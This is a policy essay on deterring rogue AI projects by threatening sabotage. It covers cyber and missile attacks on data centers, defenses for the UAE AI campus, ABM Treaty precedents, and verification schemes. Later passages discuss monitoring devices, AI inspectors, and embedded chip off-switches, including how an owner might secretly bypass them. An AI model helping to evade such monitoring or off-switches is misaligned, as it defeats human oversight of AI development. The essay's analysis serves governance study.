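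The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping hackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A frontier AI project would have people and software looking for intruders. To stop the project for months, a saboteur who broke in would also have to destroy equipment or data that its owner couldn't quickly replace.

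GPT-6 Astra had less success against the best defenses in another set of tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in attacks on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. The defenses of a project close to level 5 would presumably resemble those in the Elite challenges more than those of an ordinary company network.

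Still, AI's cyber capabilities are growing very quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months just three months earlier. At the faster rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. A company that designs its security around today's models will face much better ones before it finishes building a large data center.

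Barnett and Scher describe a compromise in which a company is safe from terrorists but still exposed to China. This compromise also becomes harder to maintain as attacks get cheaper. A terrorist group that can rent or steal a model like GPT-6.2 Astra may soon be able to carry out attacks that used to require an intelligence service, and security strong enough to stop it would also stop many states. Governments would keep some advantages, such as recruiting insiders and tampering with equipment before delivery, so the gap between states and other attackers would not close completely.

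### Whether AI helps defenders as much

Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September, in the first of Martin's articles, that AI would help attackers more than defenders because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but if a hospital lets an agent change its network without supervision, the agent could shut down the hospital's wards.

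At that time, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Soon afterward, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with cheap, capable models. The attackers used no new weaknesses, so organizations that had neglected basic precautions were suffering most.

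AI developers can slow attackers by choosing who gets the best models first. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. Many defenders had complained that ordinary models refused their requests. Days earlier, the company had said it was delaying its Astra model because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests.

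The leading AI project may be an exception to Chismon's rule. It has better models than its rivals, often months before anyone else can use them, and unusually good engineers to supervise them. If the leader is six months ahead and the length of cyber tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, its models could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's. This doesn't guarantee a successful defense, since the attacker needs only one way in. But AI could favor the defender of the project a rival most wants to sabotage, even if it favors attackers across most of the economy.

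A project running a recursion would have thousands of very capable AIs, and its managers would surely use some of them to check its own software. This would be a problem for MAIM because the project's cybersecurity would improve most in the last months before superintelligence, when its rivals were most frightened. A state that foresaw this would have a reason to attack early, while hacking still worked. A policy of leaving security at level 4 would not prevent the improvement unless the project's owner also agreed not to let its AIs fix the flaws they found.

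### Keeping thieves out while leaving a way to interrupt

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered), and availability (keeping a system running). MAIM doesn't necessarily require weakness in all three. In principle, a project could protect its models from theft and tampering while leaving rivals a way to observe its work or stop it.

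Protecting a model from theft is easier than keeping a project secret, because the model's files are so large. If the owner of a trillion-parameter model limited the data leaving the building to 1 megabit per second, copying out the model would take about six months, or six weeks if the thief compressed it to a quarter of its size. A message revealing that a recursion had begun could get out in less than a second, but so could an idea for a better algorithm. A spy who can read one kind of message can usually read the other. Inspectors who report only whether a project is following agreed rules would therefore be a better source of reassurance than spies.

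The integrity of a training run is worth protecting on almost any view of MAIM. A rival that secretly alters a run may make a dangerous model more dangerous, whereas stopping the run would delay it. The same security measures can serve both governments, since neither would want a superintelligence to exist that its makers had unknowingly trained on corrupted data.

Availability is more difficult. A data center's power and cooling can run on separate networks from its models, so an owner could defend the models to level 5 and still depend on an electricity supply that a foreign government could interrupt. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training. If the power goes out for five days, they lose five days plus any work done since the last copy. Delaney's forecast about Chinese sabotage concerns delays of at least six months. To cause a delay that long, the rival would have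 to interrupt the power repeatedly, destroy equipment, or get deep enough into the network to delete every copy. The owner could respond to repeated outages by buying generators, and an attacker able to delete every copy could probably steal or alter the model too.

Leaving the power supply exposed would also endanger everyone else who depends on it. A criminal could use the same weakness to extort money, and a cyberattack on a power plant could cut off electricity to a nearby town. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let governments stop projects by agreement. A well-protected switch would be safer than an unprotected power plant, because its designers could limit what it shut down and who could use it. But the switch would be a poor substitute for sabotage if the data center's owner could disconnect it before starting a recursion, unless the other government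 noticed in time to respond.

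## Defending compute on allied territory

Some of the largest AI data centers now under construction are in countries that could not defend them alone. Allied compute means data centers in a country that a stronger power, the patron, has promised to protect or would probably protect anyway. It is still a minority of the world's compute, since almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

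The argument about fortification is more complicated when the country hosting a data center has a patron. The host usually buys defenses against a hostile neighbor that may not be in the AI race, but those defenses can also stop an attack by a state that is. And the patron can protect the site without sending interceptors, by promising to retaliate.

### The UAE-US AI campus

In May 2025, the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. It would be the largest outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would build it and American companies would operate the data centers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion.

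Iran has threatened the campus by name. In April 2026, a month after Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers in the region, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. In October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

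In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly redesigning the project. The article, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), relies on six unnamed people, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Four of them said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the country.

Very little of the redesign is settled. Construction of the first phase began in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. Reuters' sources expected this phase to go ahead as planned, with some added protection from air attack. Officials were only considering whether to put other facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters is less clear about air defenses. It first lists them among the measures under consideration,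 but then cites three sources who said the redesign was already incorporating interceptors and jamming equipment. Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and backup cooling were "likely."

Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details. Six weeks later, its chief executive still presented the campus as a base for exporting AI services, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

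### Defenses bought against Iran

The UAE has an obvious reason, unrelated to superintelligence, to protect the campus from Iran. But interceptors bought for that purpose can also be used against missiles fired by other countries. If American companies someday ran a frontier project in Abu Dhabi, China or Russia might want to be able to disable it, and the UAE's defenses would make that harder.

Allied compute is also easier for a great power to attack than compute in the patron's own country. The Modern War Institute notes that data centers within American or Chinese borders have some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. A campus in Abu Dhabi lacks that protection, and China's DF-26, which can carry a conventional warhead about 4,000 kilometers, could reach it from western China. The United States would also be less likely to mistake a missile heading toward the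 Gulf for the start of a nuclear attack on itself.

MAIM's proponents could see allied compute as an unusually good target for sabotage. If the United States moved an important project to the Gulf, China's threat to sabotage it would be more credible than if the project had stayed in Texas. Defending the Gulf site would make that threat less credible.

Defending data centers on allied territory would probably not weaken deterrence by sabotage very much. The supply of interceptors is limited, so an attacker can exhaust it, and a war with Iran might do so first. Dispersing and burying the data centers would give longer-lasting protection. A vault inside an Emirati mountain would protect its contents from a Chinese missile even if the government had built it only to guard against Iran.

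### Three defenses that worried a third country

Other governments have built defenses against one country and alarmed another. The American Sentinel system of 1967 is the earliest of the three best-known cases. Robert McNamara justified it as a defense against a small Chinese attack, but the Soviet Union had to consider what else the system could do. As designed, it could have done little against the Soviets, who had many hundreds of missiles and were rapidly building more. But its radars and interceptor sites would have been a start on a heavier system, and McNamara warned of pressure to expand it.

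The Soviet Union was badly placed to complain, since it was building its own defenses. Its clearest response came in June 1968, days after the Senate voted to go ahead with Sentinel, when Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Sentinel's supporters took this as proof that the system gave the United States something to bargain with. The Soviet missile buildup also continued, but it is hard to trace any particular Soviet weapon to Sentinel, because the buildup had begun earlier and President Nixon replaced the system after 18 months.

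The American interceptors in Romania and Poland caused a much longer dispute. The United States built both sites to protect Europe from Iranian missiles. In 2011, President Dmitry Medvedev claimed that the planned system was really aimed at Russia, and a Russian general said it would be able to intercept Russia's intercontinental missiles by 2015. An article in The Moscow Times (2011) reports these claims but rejects them, citing a technical analysis of the American plans.

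Later calculations mostly supported the Americans. A joint committee of American and Russian scientists found that an interceptor in Poland would have to fly faster than 5.5 kilometers per second to catch a missile flying from western Russia to Washington. The National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) puts the interceptors in Romania at around 3.5 kilometers per second and the best ones planned for Poland at around 4.5. It concludes that the sites have a negligible effect on Russia's ability to retaliate. The Americans also offered to let Russian experts measure the interceptors' speed with their own equipment.

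But Russia's worries about what might come later were more reasonable. An earlier American plan would have put ten faster interceptors in Poland, which could in theory have reached Russian missiles. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) calculated that an improved version of the slower interceptor could also reach them if fired from ships, though it expected decoys to defeat it. In 2020, an American ship destroyed a target resembling an intercontinental missile with the slower type of interceptor planned for Poland.

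Russia also argued that the launchers could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, as similar launchers do on ships. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) replies that the Romanian site lacks that capability and that the agreement with Romania allows only defensive use. That reply didn't settle the matter, because an agreement between the United States and Romania won't reassure a country that distrusts the United States. In August 2019, weeks after the treaty banning such missiles on land ended, the United States tested a cruise missile from a launcher of the same family.

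Russia's response was mostly talk. *Romania Missile Defense Site Activated* (Arms Control Association, 2016) reports that when the Romanian site opened in May 2016, President Putin said Russia would have to think about how to neutralize the threat. But his meetings with defense officials that week produced no practical countermeasure, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Russia's counter to missile defence pushes Europe together*. Russia did later base Iskander missiles permanently in Kaliningrad, next to Poland, which Medvedev had threatened to do in response to the system. But Russia was also giving Iskanders to army units elsewhere, so it might have sent them to Kaliningrad anyway. After the Polish site opened in November 2024, with only 24 interceptors, Russia's foreign ministry said the site had long been a priority target.

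In 2016, Seoul and Washington agreed to deploy a battery of THAAD, an American system that intercepts missiles as they descend, in South Korea to protect against North Korea. China objected that the battery would damage China's security. Chinese missiles bound for the United States would pass far out of the interceptors' reach. China's more serious complaint was about the radar, which in one mode could reach deep into China and might help American defenses elsewhere tell warheads from decoys. South Korea said the radar would operate only in its shorter-range mode. The United States also already had two radars of the same type in Japan, so the new one added less than China implied.

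China punished South Korea, rather than the United States, over the THAAD battery. It stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of Lotte's stores in China because the company had provided land for the battery. South Korean businesses lost billions of dollars. In October 2017, Seoul said it was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile defense network and would not turn its security cooperation with the United States and Japan into an alliance. The existing battery stayed, and relations with China improved.

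All three objectors worried at least as much about what the defenses might become as about what they could do at the time. This worry should be stronger for data centers, because engineers can add interceptors to a site much faster than they could build a national missile defense. The South Korean case also suggests a milder response than sabotage. China is one of the UAE's largest trading partners, so if it objected to an Emirati bunker, it could threaten to restrict trade before threatening a missile strike.

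The Gulf case is worse because interceptors around a data center in Abu Dhabi would be in the right place to intercept a Chinese or Russian missile aimed at it. Physicists could dismiss Russia's main complaint about interceptors in Poland because those are poorly placed to protect the United States from Russian missiles.

### The ban on deploying defenses abroad

Article IX of the ABM Treaty prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from transferring ABM systems to other states or deploying them outside their own territory. Without this article, either country could have kept to the limits at home while building more interceptors and radars in allied countries. A ban on fortifying AI data centers would need a similar provision, or companies could move their most important projects to a well-defended ally.

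But the treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and it covered only defenses against strategic missiles, the long-range weapons they aimed at each other. Both could sell defenses against shorter-range missiles to anyone, and the United States sent Patriots to Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. The UAE can also buy from countries outside any agreement between the great powers, such as South Korea, which supplies its M-SAM II interceptors.

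The treaty also prohibited giving other defenses the ability to counter strategic missiles, but did not specify how to determine whether a defense had that ability. In the 1990s, the United States wanted better theater defenses, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles, and needed to know which ones were legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes the negotiations that followed. Washington proposed that the treaty cover an interceptor only if it had demonstrated the ability to hit a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. That limit would have allowed defenses against a Chinese missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers, but was still below the speed of strategic missiles, which reach at least 7 kilometers per second. Russia wanted to judge systems by what they might be able to do,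 even if untested, and to limit the speed of the interceptors themselves.

Under the agreements of September 1997, interceptors that flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second were legal as long as neither country tested them against targets that exceeded 5 kilometers per second or had a range of over 3,500 kilometers. THAAD, which flew at about 2.8 kilometers per second, qualified. The same testing limits applied to faster interceptors, but these weren't automatically legal, and each country had to judge for itself whether its own complied with the treaty.

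The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997), which covered the faster interceptors, also banned basing them in space. It added principles that could not be verified by testing. Theater defenses were not to pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces, and their number and location had to be consistent with the missiles they were meant to stop. The two countries agreed to exchange information about their programs every year and to announce tests in advance.

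These agreements never took effect. If they had, they would have prohibited the 2020 test against a target resembling an intercontinental missile.

### A speed limit for defending data centers

Governments could in principle draw a similar line that allows defenses against drones but not against a great power's missiles. Iran's propeller-driven attack drones fly at about 0.05 kilometers per second, while even a ballistic missile with a range of 300 kilometers reaches about 1.7. Suppose governments agreed not to protect data centers with any weapon tested against targets faster than sound, which travels at about 0.34 kilometers per second. Owners could still use guns, jammers and interceptor drones, but not Patriots or THAAD. China could still destroy a data center with ballistic missiles, so its threat of sabotage would remain.

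The UAE would never accept this, because Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at it in 2026. The agreement would have to permit defenses against Iran's missiles, which aren't much slower than the ones China would use. The rough speeds below assume that each missile takes the most efficient path to its target.

| Weapon and route | Approximate distance | Approximate top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian drone to Abu Dhabi | Varies | 0.05 km/s |
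| Ballistic missile from near Tehran to Abu Dhabi | 1,300 km | 3.4 km/s |
| Ballistic missile from western China to Abu Dhabi | 2,600 km | 4.6 km/s |
| Intercontinental missile from China to Texas | Over 10,000 km | 7 km/s or more |

Under the 1997 limit of 5 kilometers per second, a Chinese missile aimed at Abu Dhabi would count as a theater missile, so the UAE could legally test and deploy interceptors against it. A limit of 4 kilometers per second would separate the Iranian missile (3.4) from the Chinese one (4.6), but an interceptor that reliably hits the slower missile will often have some chance of hitting the faster one. Chinese officials would complain, as Russia did in the 1990s, that a system can have a capability nobody has demonstrated.

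Sizing the defenses to the threat wouldn't help either. A defense large enough to handle the hundreds of missiles Iran fired at the UAE would be more than large enough for many of the salvos China might launch.

A speed limit would work better in Texas, because the only ballistic missiles that could reach it from China are intercontinental. The United States could defend a data center there against drones and shorter-range missiles without also stopping intercontinental ones. But Texas needs such defenses much less, because it has no neighbor like Iran.

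Even defenses against drones would interfere with some sabotage by great powers. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to destroy bombers far from the front. China could try the same thing against a data center, and might prefer it to a missile strike because it would be easier to deny. Jammers and guns that stopped the drones would leave China with the missile strike, which is more dangerous. Good cybersecurity creates the same problem, but this is a weak reason to leave a data center open to attack by every group that can buy a drone.

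### When allied compute matters to deterrence

Most allied data centers only serve ordinary customers, so defending them does not interfere with MAIM. Serving ordinary customers is also the main announced purpose of the Abu Dhabi campus. The Commerce Department says the campus will provide "regional compute" and fast service to the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE.

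That purpose could change. The same chips could run thousands of automated researchers, and a July 2026 US export rule makes this easier. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the rule lets G42 buy millions of advanced chips and host frontier models without the security conditions that the Commerce Department had attached to earlier shipments. Before the war, Gulf officials hoped to train their own frontier models. If they trained them on the campus, a rival would have reason to care about it regardless of how the United States used it.

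A site that only serves customers can also matter as a reserve. Suppose the United States has 90 percent of its usable compute at home and 10 percent in allied countries. If a rival destroys nine tenths of the compute at home, only 9 percent of the original total survives there, and the allied sites hold more than half of what is left. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace lost data centers, particularly in wartime (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026). A protected reserve abroad would therefore be valuable to them, and a rival planning to sabotage an American project would have to attack that reserve as well.

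The reserve is useful only if the patron can take it over. An American government could order companies at home to give their chips to one project, but in Abu Dhabi it would need the cooperation of G42 and the Emirati government. The UAE Embassy says that G42 gives American partners continuous, verifiable visibility over American chips in the country. That visibility alone would not let Washington command the chips, although American companies operating the data centers would have some practical control. Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become mostly American-owned, which would make it easier for Washington to use the campus.

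Chinese access would have the opposite effect. Just Security warns that the July rule removed limits on China's remote use of Emirati data centers. If Chinese companies rented a large share of the campus, bombing it would also hurt China, and defending it would be less of a provocation. American officials would still object, since they have spent years trying to keep advanced chips from China.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which AI assets and workloads can go in which countries, and under what conditions. The same questions are a good way to decide which defenses should worry a rival. Interceptors in Abu Dhabi, for example, would matter a great deal to a rival if the data center they protected stored a copy of the best American model and Washington could switch the whole campus to AI research within a week.

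The war may keep the campus too small to matter. Just Security estimates that a six-month delay, somewhat higher construction costs and war insurance would be enough to make a data center in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States. Bunkers and interceptors would add to the cost unless the Emirati government paid for them.

### A promise to retaliate as a form of defense

The defender of MAIM who called threats of retaliation "effective hardening" was discussing American data centers, but the term fits allied ones even better, because allies already depend on such threats. In the earlier decision model, the rival would lose 40 by attacking and avert a harm of 100 if the attack succeeded, so it would attack a site that it had a 0.7 chance of disabling. Interceptors that halved the chance to 0.35 would prevent the attack, and so would a pledge of retaliation that doubled the rival's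 loss to 80.

A pledge can also lower the disabling chance by making the rival afraid to send a large enough force. Fear of the patron might, for example, limit the rival to 30 missiles instead of 100. Against the defended campus that takes ten hits to disable, the attack's chance of success would then fall from about 55 percent to less than 0.1 percent, even with no added interceptors.

Anyone who opposes interceptors at the Abu Dhabi campus because they would protect a bid for superintelligence should also oppose an American promise to retaliate if the campus is attacked. A ban on fortification that allowed such promises would favor the United States, which has many more allies than China.

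A government can announce a pledge to retaliate almost immediately. Bunkers take years to build, which gives a rival time to attack before they are finished. But a pledge deters a rival only to the extent that the rival believes it. Suppose China would lose 10 units of value by attacking a data center if nobody retaliated and 110 if the United States did. If Chinese leaders see a 30 percent chance of retaliation, their expected loss is 40 units, and if they see an 80 percent chance, it is 90. They might put the chance at 80 percent for a data center in Texas but much lower for one in Abu Dhabi, since American voters may not want to fight China over an Emirati building.

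The United States has not made its commitment to the UAE very clear. It named the country a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the two governments signed a letter of intent to expand the partnership in 2025, according to the UAE Embassy. Neither is a mutual defense treaty like NATO's. The American troops near the campus may deter China more than either step, because a large strike could kill some of them.

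American troops in the Gulf did not protect it from Iran. The United States was already bombing Iran when Iran hit Amazon's data centers, so Iran had less to fear from American retaliation than a country at peace would. The troops may even have attracted attacks, since Iran was targeting countries that hosted American forces. The UAE therefore has good reason to want interceptors as well as American promises, even if the promises alone would deter China.

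## Whether limits on defenses could be agreed and checked

Hendrycks and colleagues call for "formal understandings" against fortifying AI data centers but do not specify the terms. Negotiators would have to define fortification by something they could measure, such as the thickness of rock or the number of interceptors or sites. The United States, China, and the countries that host their companies' data centers would all have to sign.

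### Why the ABM Treaty was easy to check

Soviet objections to on-site inspections obstructed arms control for years. The agreements of the early 1970s therefore relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and spies, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). These methods were enough to verify the ABM Treaty because missile defenses needed fixed launchers and radars that were as big as office buildings and took years to build. The treaty also barred each country from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding anything from them.

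In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, and this one was deep inland. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. Both governments knew the building was a radar and where it stood, but they argued for six years about its purpose.

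Disputes about purpose would be much more common with data centers than with giant radars, which hardly anyone needs for commercial reasons. Companies routinely buy thick walls, spare substations and second sites for commercial reasons.

### Limits on burial and interceptors

An agreement could ban putting large numbers of AI chips under more than five meters of rock or concrete. The digging needed to break the ban would be hard to hide. A one-gigawatt site might need three million cubic meters of cavern, and broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock. Removing the rubble would take about 225,000 large truckloads, or 200 a day for three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction, and that infrared satellites could spot a working data center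 by its unusually steady temperature.

But satellites probably can't distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one. A government could dig a cavern for a hydroelectric plant and later fill it with chips, or lease an old mine to avoid digging. Inspectors could make this harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that they compare a data center with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms, but this would work only at sites the owner had declared. The ban would also obstruct harmless projects, such as Norway's underground data centers.

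A ban on stationing advanced interceptors near data centers would be difficult because many data centers are close to Washington. The world's largest cluster is in Northern Virginia, around 50 kilometers from the White House. Interceptors that protect Washington from ballistic missiles could also protect many of those data centers. The ABM Treaty allowed defenses within 150 kilometers of each capital, an area that would have covered the whole cluster. A ban would have to either leave Washington undefended or exempt some of the most valuable compute in the country.

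Satellites can photograph interceptor launchers, but many launchers are on trucks. A government could obey the ban for years and then move a battery next to a data center within days. Its rival would probably notice during a crisis, when it would be most likely to assume the worst. A geographic limit also wouldn't restrict the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome, which could protect a data center in Texas as well as any other site. To restrict those, governments would have to revive the ban on space-based defenses that ended with the ABM Treaty in 2002. They would also have to define which interceptors were permitted. Negotiators agreed on a definition in 1997, but it never took effect.

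### Limits on dispersed and undeclared sites

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit dispersal by forbidding countries to spread AI chips across more locations than could be monitored. The treaty's technical body could order a country to consolidate its chips further. The body would keep a register of every chip in the monitored clusters, including its location and connections, and governments would have to announce transfers at least 14 days in advance. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had overseen their destruction, so nobody could secretly keep using chips they had declared broken.

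The draft would consolidate chips to make them easier to watch, but this would also make them easier to destroy. Inspectors could check the number of large sites fairly well. The burden would fall on companies that build at many sites to get enough electricity. A company could evade the limit by placing chips in ordinary data centers, so under the draft, countries should avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers.

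Governments could instead limit how fast distant sites communicate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal to keep communication with chips outside an authorized group below one gigabyte (eight gigabits) per second. Chips with such built-in limits don't exist yet. The limit might also achieve little, because Google DeepMind's method for training one model at several data centers needed only 0.84 gigabits per second in simulations, about a tenth of what the rule would allow.

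A ban on undeclared sites is the most promising of these limits, because it prohibits secrecy but still lets owners protect the sites they declare. Inspectors could compare a country's declarations with satellite images, news reports and the records of companies that sell specialized data center equipment. The draft treaty cites as precedent a classified 1991 agreement that accompanied the START I treaty and arranged for the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange the coordinates of their strategic weapons.

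The superpowers could risk revealing those coordinates because each had hardened silos and submarines at sea, so the other could not disarm it even with a complete map. A map of exposed data centers would be far more useful to an attacker. Governments would therefore be more willing to declare protected sites than exposed ones, so a ban on fortification would make a ban on secret sites harder to negotiate.

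Inspectors would miss some compute in any case. *If you can't trust then verify* compares tracking AI chips to tracking the fissile material used in nuclear weapons, since both are scarce and essential. But if a country owned the equivalent of five million H100 chips, even if inspectors could account for 98 percent of them, the missing 100,000 would match one of the leading data centers of mid-2024.

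### Why governments would refuse

A country whose data centers are under attack will not agree to leave them exposed. Within weeks of Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Russia was planning to protect the company's other sites, and the UAE is redesigning its AI campus because of Iran. Neither government would be persuaded to stop by the argument that its defenses might disturb a balance between the United States and China.

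An agreement could allow fire walls, jammers and defenses against drones, and prohibit only deep burial and advanced interceptors. But a country that signed would still have to trust every government and armed group outside the agreement not to attack the data centers it left exposed. The same worry helped end the ABM Treaty. When President George W. Bush withdrew, he argued that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had never signed it, such as North Korea.

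Equal rules would also leave far more wealth exposed in the United States than in China, because the United States has several times as much compute. The choice of threshold would be contentious too, since a rule for sites with at least 200,000 H100-equivalents would cover Colossus 2 in Memphis but not Huawei's data center at Horinger, which has about half that many. American negotiators would want something in return, perhaps much more openness about Chinese projects. China would probably ask for better chips, since US export controls are the main reason its sites are smaller.

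Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, think the threat of sabotage could push reluctant states toward agreements, because the alternative is a race that everyone treats as a national emergency. That could work between the United States and China, but an agreement between them would not protect the UAE from Iran.

### Enforcing a ban by threat

In the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggested that some limits don't need an agreement, because a country could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data center. The defender acknowledged that other limits would require both sides to cooperate.

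Burial suits this approach better than other defenses do, because a big excavation is visible, can't move and stays vulnerable for years. If the builder believed the threat, it would never start digging, and nobody would have to carry the threat out.

It may not believe the threat, however. In the earlier decision model, an attack leaves the rival worse off by 40 and averts a harm of 100 if it stops a dangerous project. Suppose a bunker will reduce an attack's chance of success from 90 percent to 30. Attacking the finished bunker would not be worthwhile, so the rival would have to attack during construction. That is worthwhile only if the rival thinks the project is at least 44 percent likely to be dangerous. A threat to bomb every large bunker is therefore much less credible than a threat to bomb one clearly meant for a recursion. A government that has publicly made the broader threat may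 also feel obliged to attack a harmless site to protect its reputation.

An early attack would also destroy very little. Before the chips arrive, the site is mostly tunnels, which are a small part of the total cost. The owner could dig again somewhere else and hide the new site more carefully.

Israel bombed unfinished nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. After the first attack, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons program. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but held back even though China had no bomb until 1964. An American strike on a Chinese tunnel would be much more dangerous today because China keeps some of its nuclear missiles underground, and its leaders might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm them.

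### Checking what a defended site is doing

Another approach is to let owners build whatever defenses they like and reassure rivals in some other way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement for nuclear facilities in 1988 and have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992. MAIM's proponents could not accept such a promise on its own, because it would also protect a recursion.

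The United States and China would each need to know that the other had no recursive AI self-improvement under way. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President JD Vance saying he didn't know whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. Inspections could address this worry directly, whereas a ban on bunkers would leave chips exposed without showing either government how the other was using them.

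The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments could verify AI work in data centers within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme requires simple monitoring devices inside data centers, which might record samples of what the chips do. The owner would declare which program produced each sample. A separate data center, verified by both governments, would then rerun some of this work to see whether the results matched, without exposing private data.

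Inspectors would still have to visit, but they wouldn't need to examine everything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that they check randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters for signs of tampering with the monitoring. If an owner had tampered with one rack in a hundred, checking 300 racks at random would expose the tampering about 95 percent of the time.

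A recursion is harder to recognize than a large training run, because the models doing the research would write code and run experiments much as they do for ordinary customers. Rerunning a sample of the work could confirm which model did it, but not whether humans were still directing the research. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AIs read the code and commands on-site and report only whether the project is following the rules. Both governments would have to trust these AI inspectors. Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers that such tools do not exist yet and may not be ready until progress toward superintelligence has passed critical thresholds.

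Location checks are further along. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometers of the server. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that current chips are probably not secure enough to stop owners from faking the results.

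These checks could help inspectors find chips that had left a declared site, but they couldn't show what a chip was computing or whether someone had moved it from a warehouse into a nearby bunker.

### A bunker with a joint off-switch

Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off-switches among the measures that could make MAIM more stable. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design with thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each controlling an essential part of its circuitry. The chip would stop working unless it kept receiving authorization, and each renewal could require approval from several parties. If Washington and Beijing both had to sign a weekly license, either could shut down the chips within a week by refusing. Scattering the blocks across the chip would make them much harder to remove than a single switch on the building's power supply.

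In theory, a bunker full of such chips meets MAIM's aim. In the decision model, the racer holds back if it expects a more than 58 percent chance of losing its project. If the bunker reduces a missile's chance of success to 30 percent but the off-switch works 80 percent of the time, the racer still holds back, and it can protect its data center from Iran. Using the switch would also kill nobody, and a government that used it by mistake could turn the chips back on.

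But if the owner secretly found a way around the switch, the bunker would protect the recursion. If the chance of that were 50 percent, the switch in this example would work only 40 percent of the time, and the racer would go ahead. Anyone who wants to preserve the threat of disabling a project should therefore want its off-switches installed and tested before its bunker is built.

Chips with off-switches are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls hardware-embedded enforcement "largely theoretical" and points out that new chips take years to design and even longer to replace old ones. Rapid growth in compute would help. If compute doubled every year and all new chips had off-switches, the old chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But they would still provide as much compute as the country had when the rule began, which might be enough for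 a recursion if researchers had found better algorithms by then.

Governments might also abuse the switch. If China could veto American licenses without harming itself, it could threaten to shut down American companies in a trade dispute. The rules could require that any refusal stop both countries' chips, but the United States would lose far more. Applying the switch only to frontier research sites would spare hospitals and ordinary businesses, but inspectors would then have to make sure nobody moved the research onto the exempt chips.

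### What the United States and China discussed in 2026

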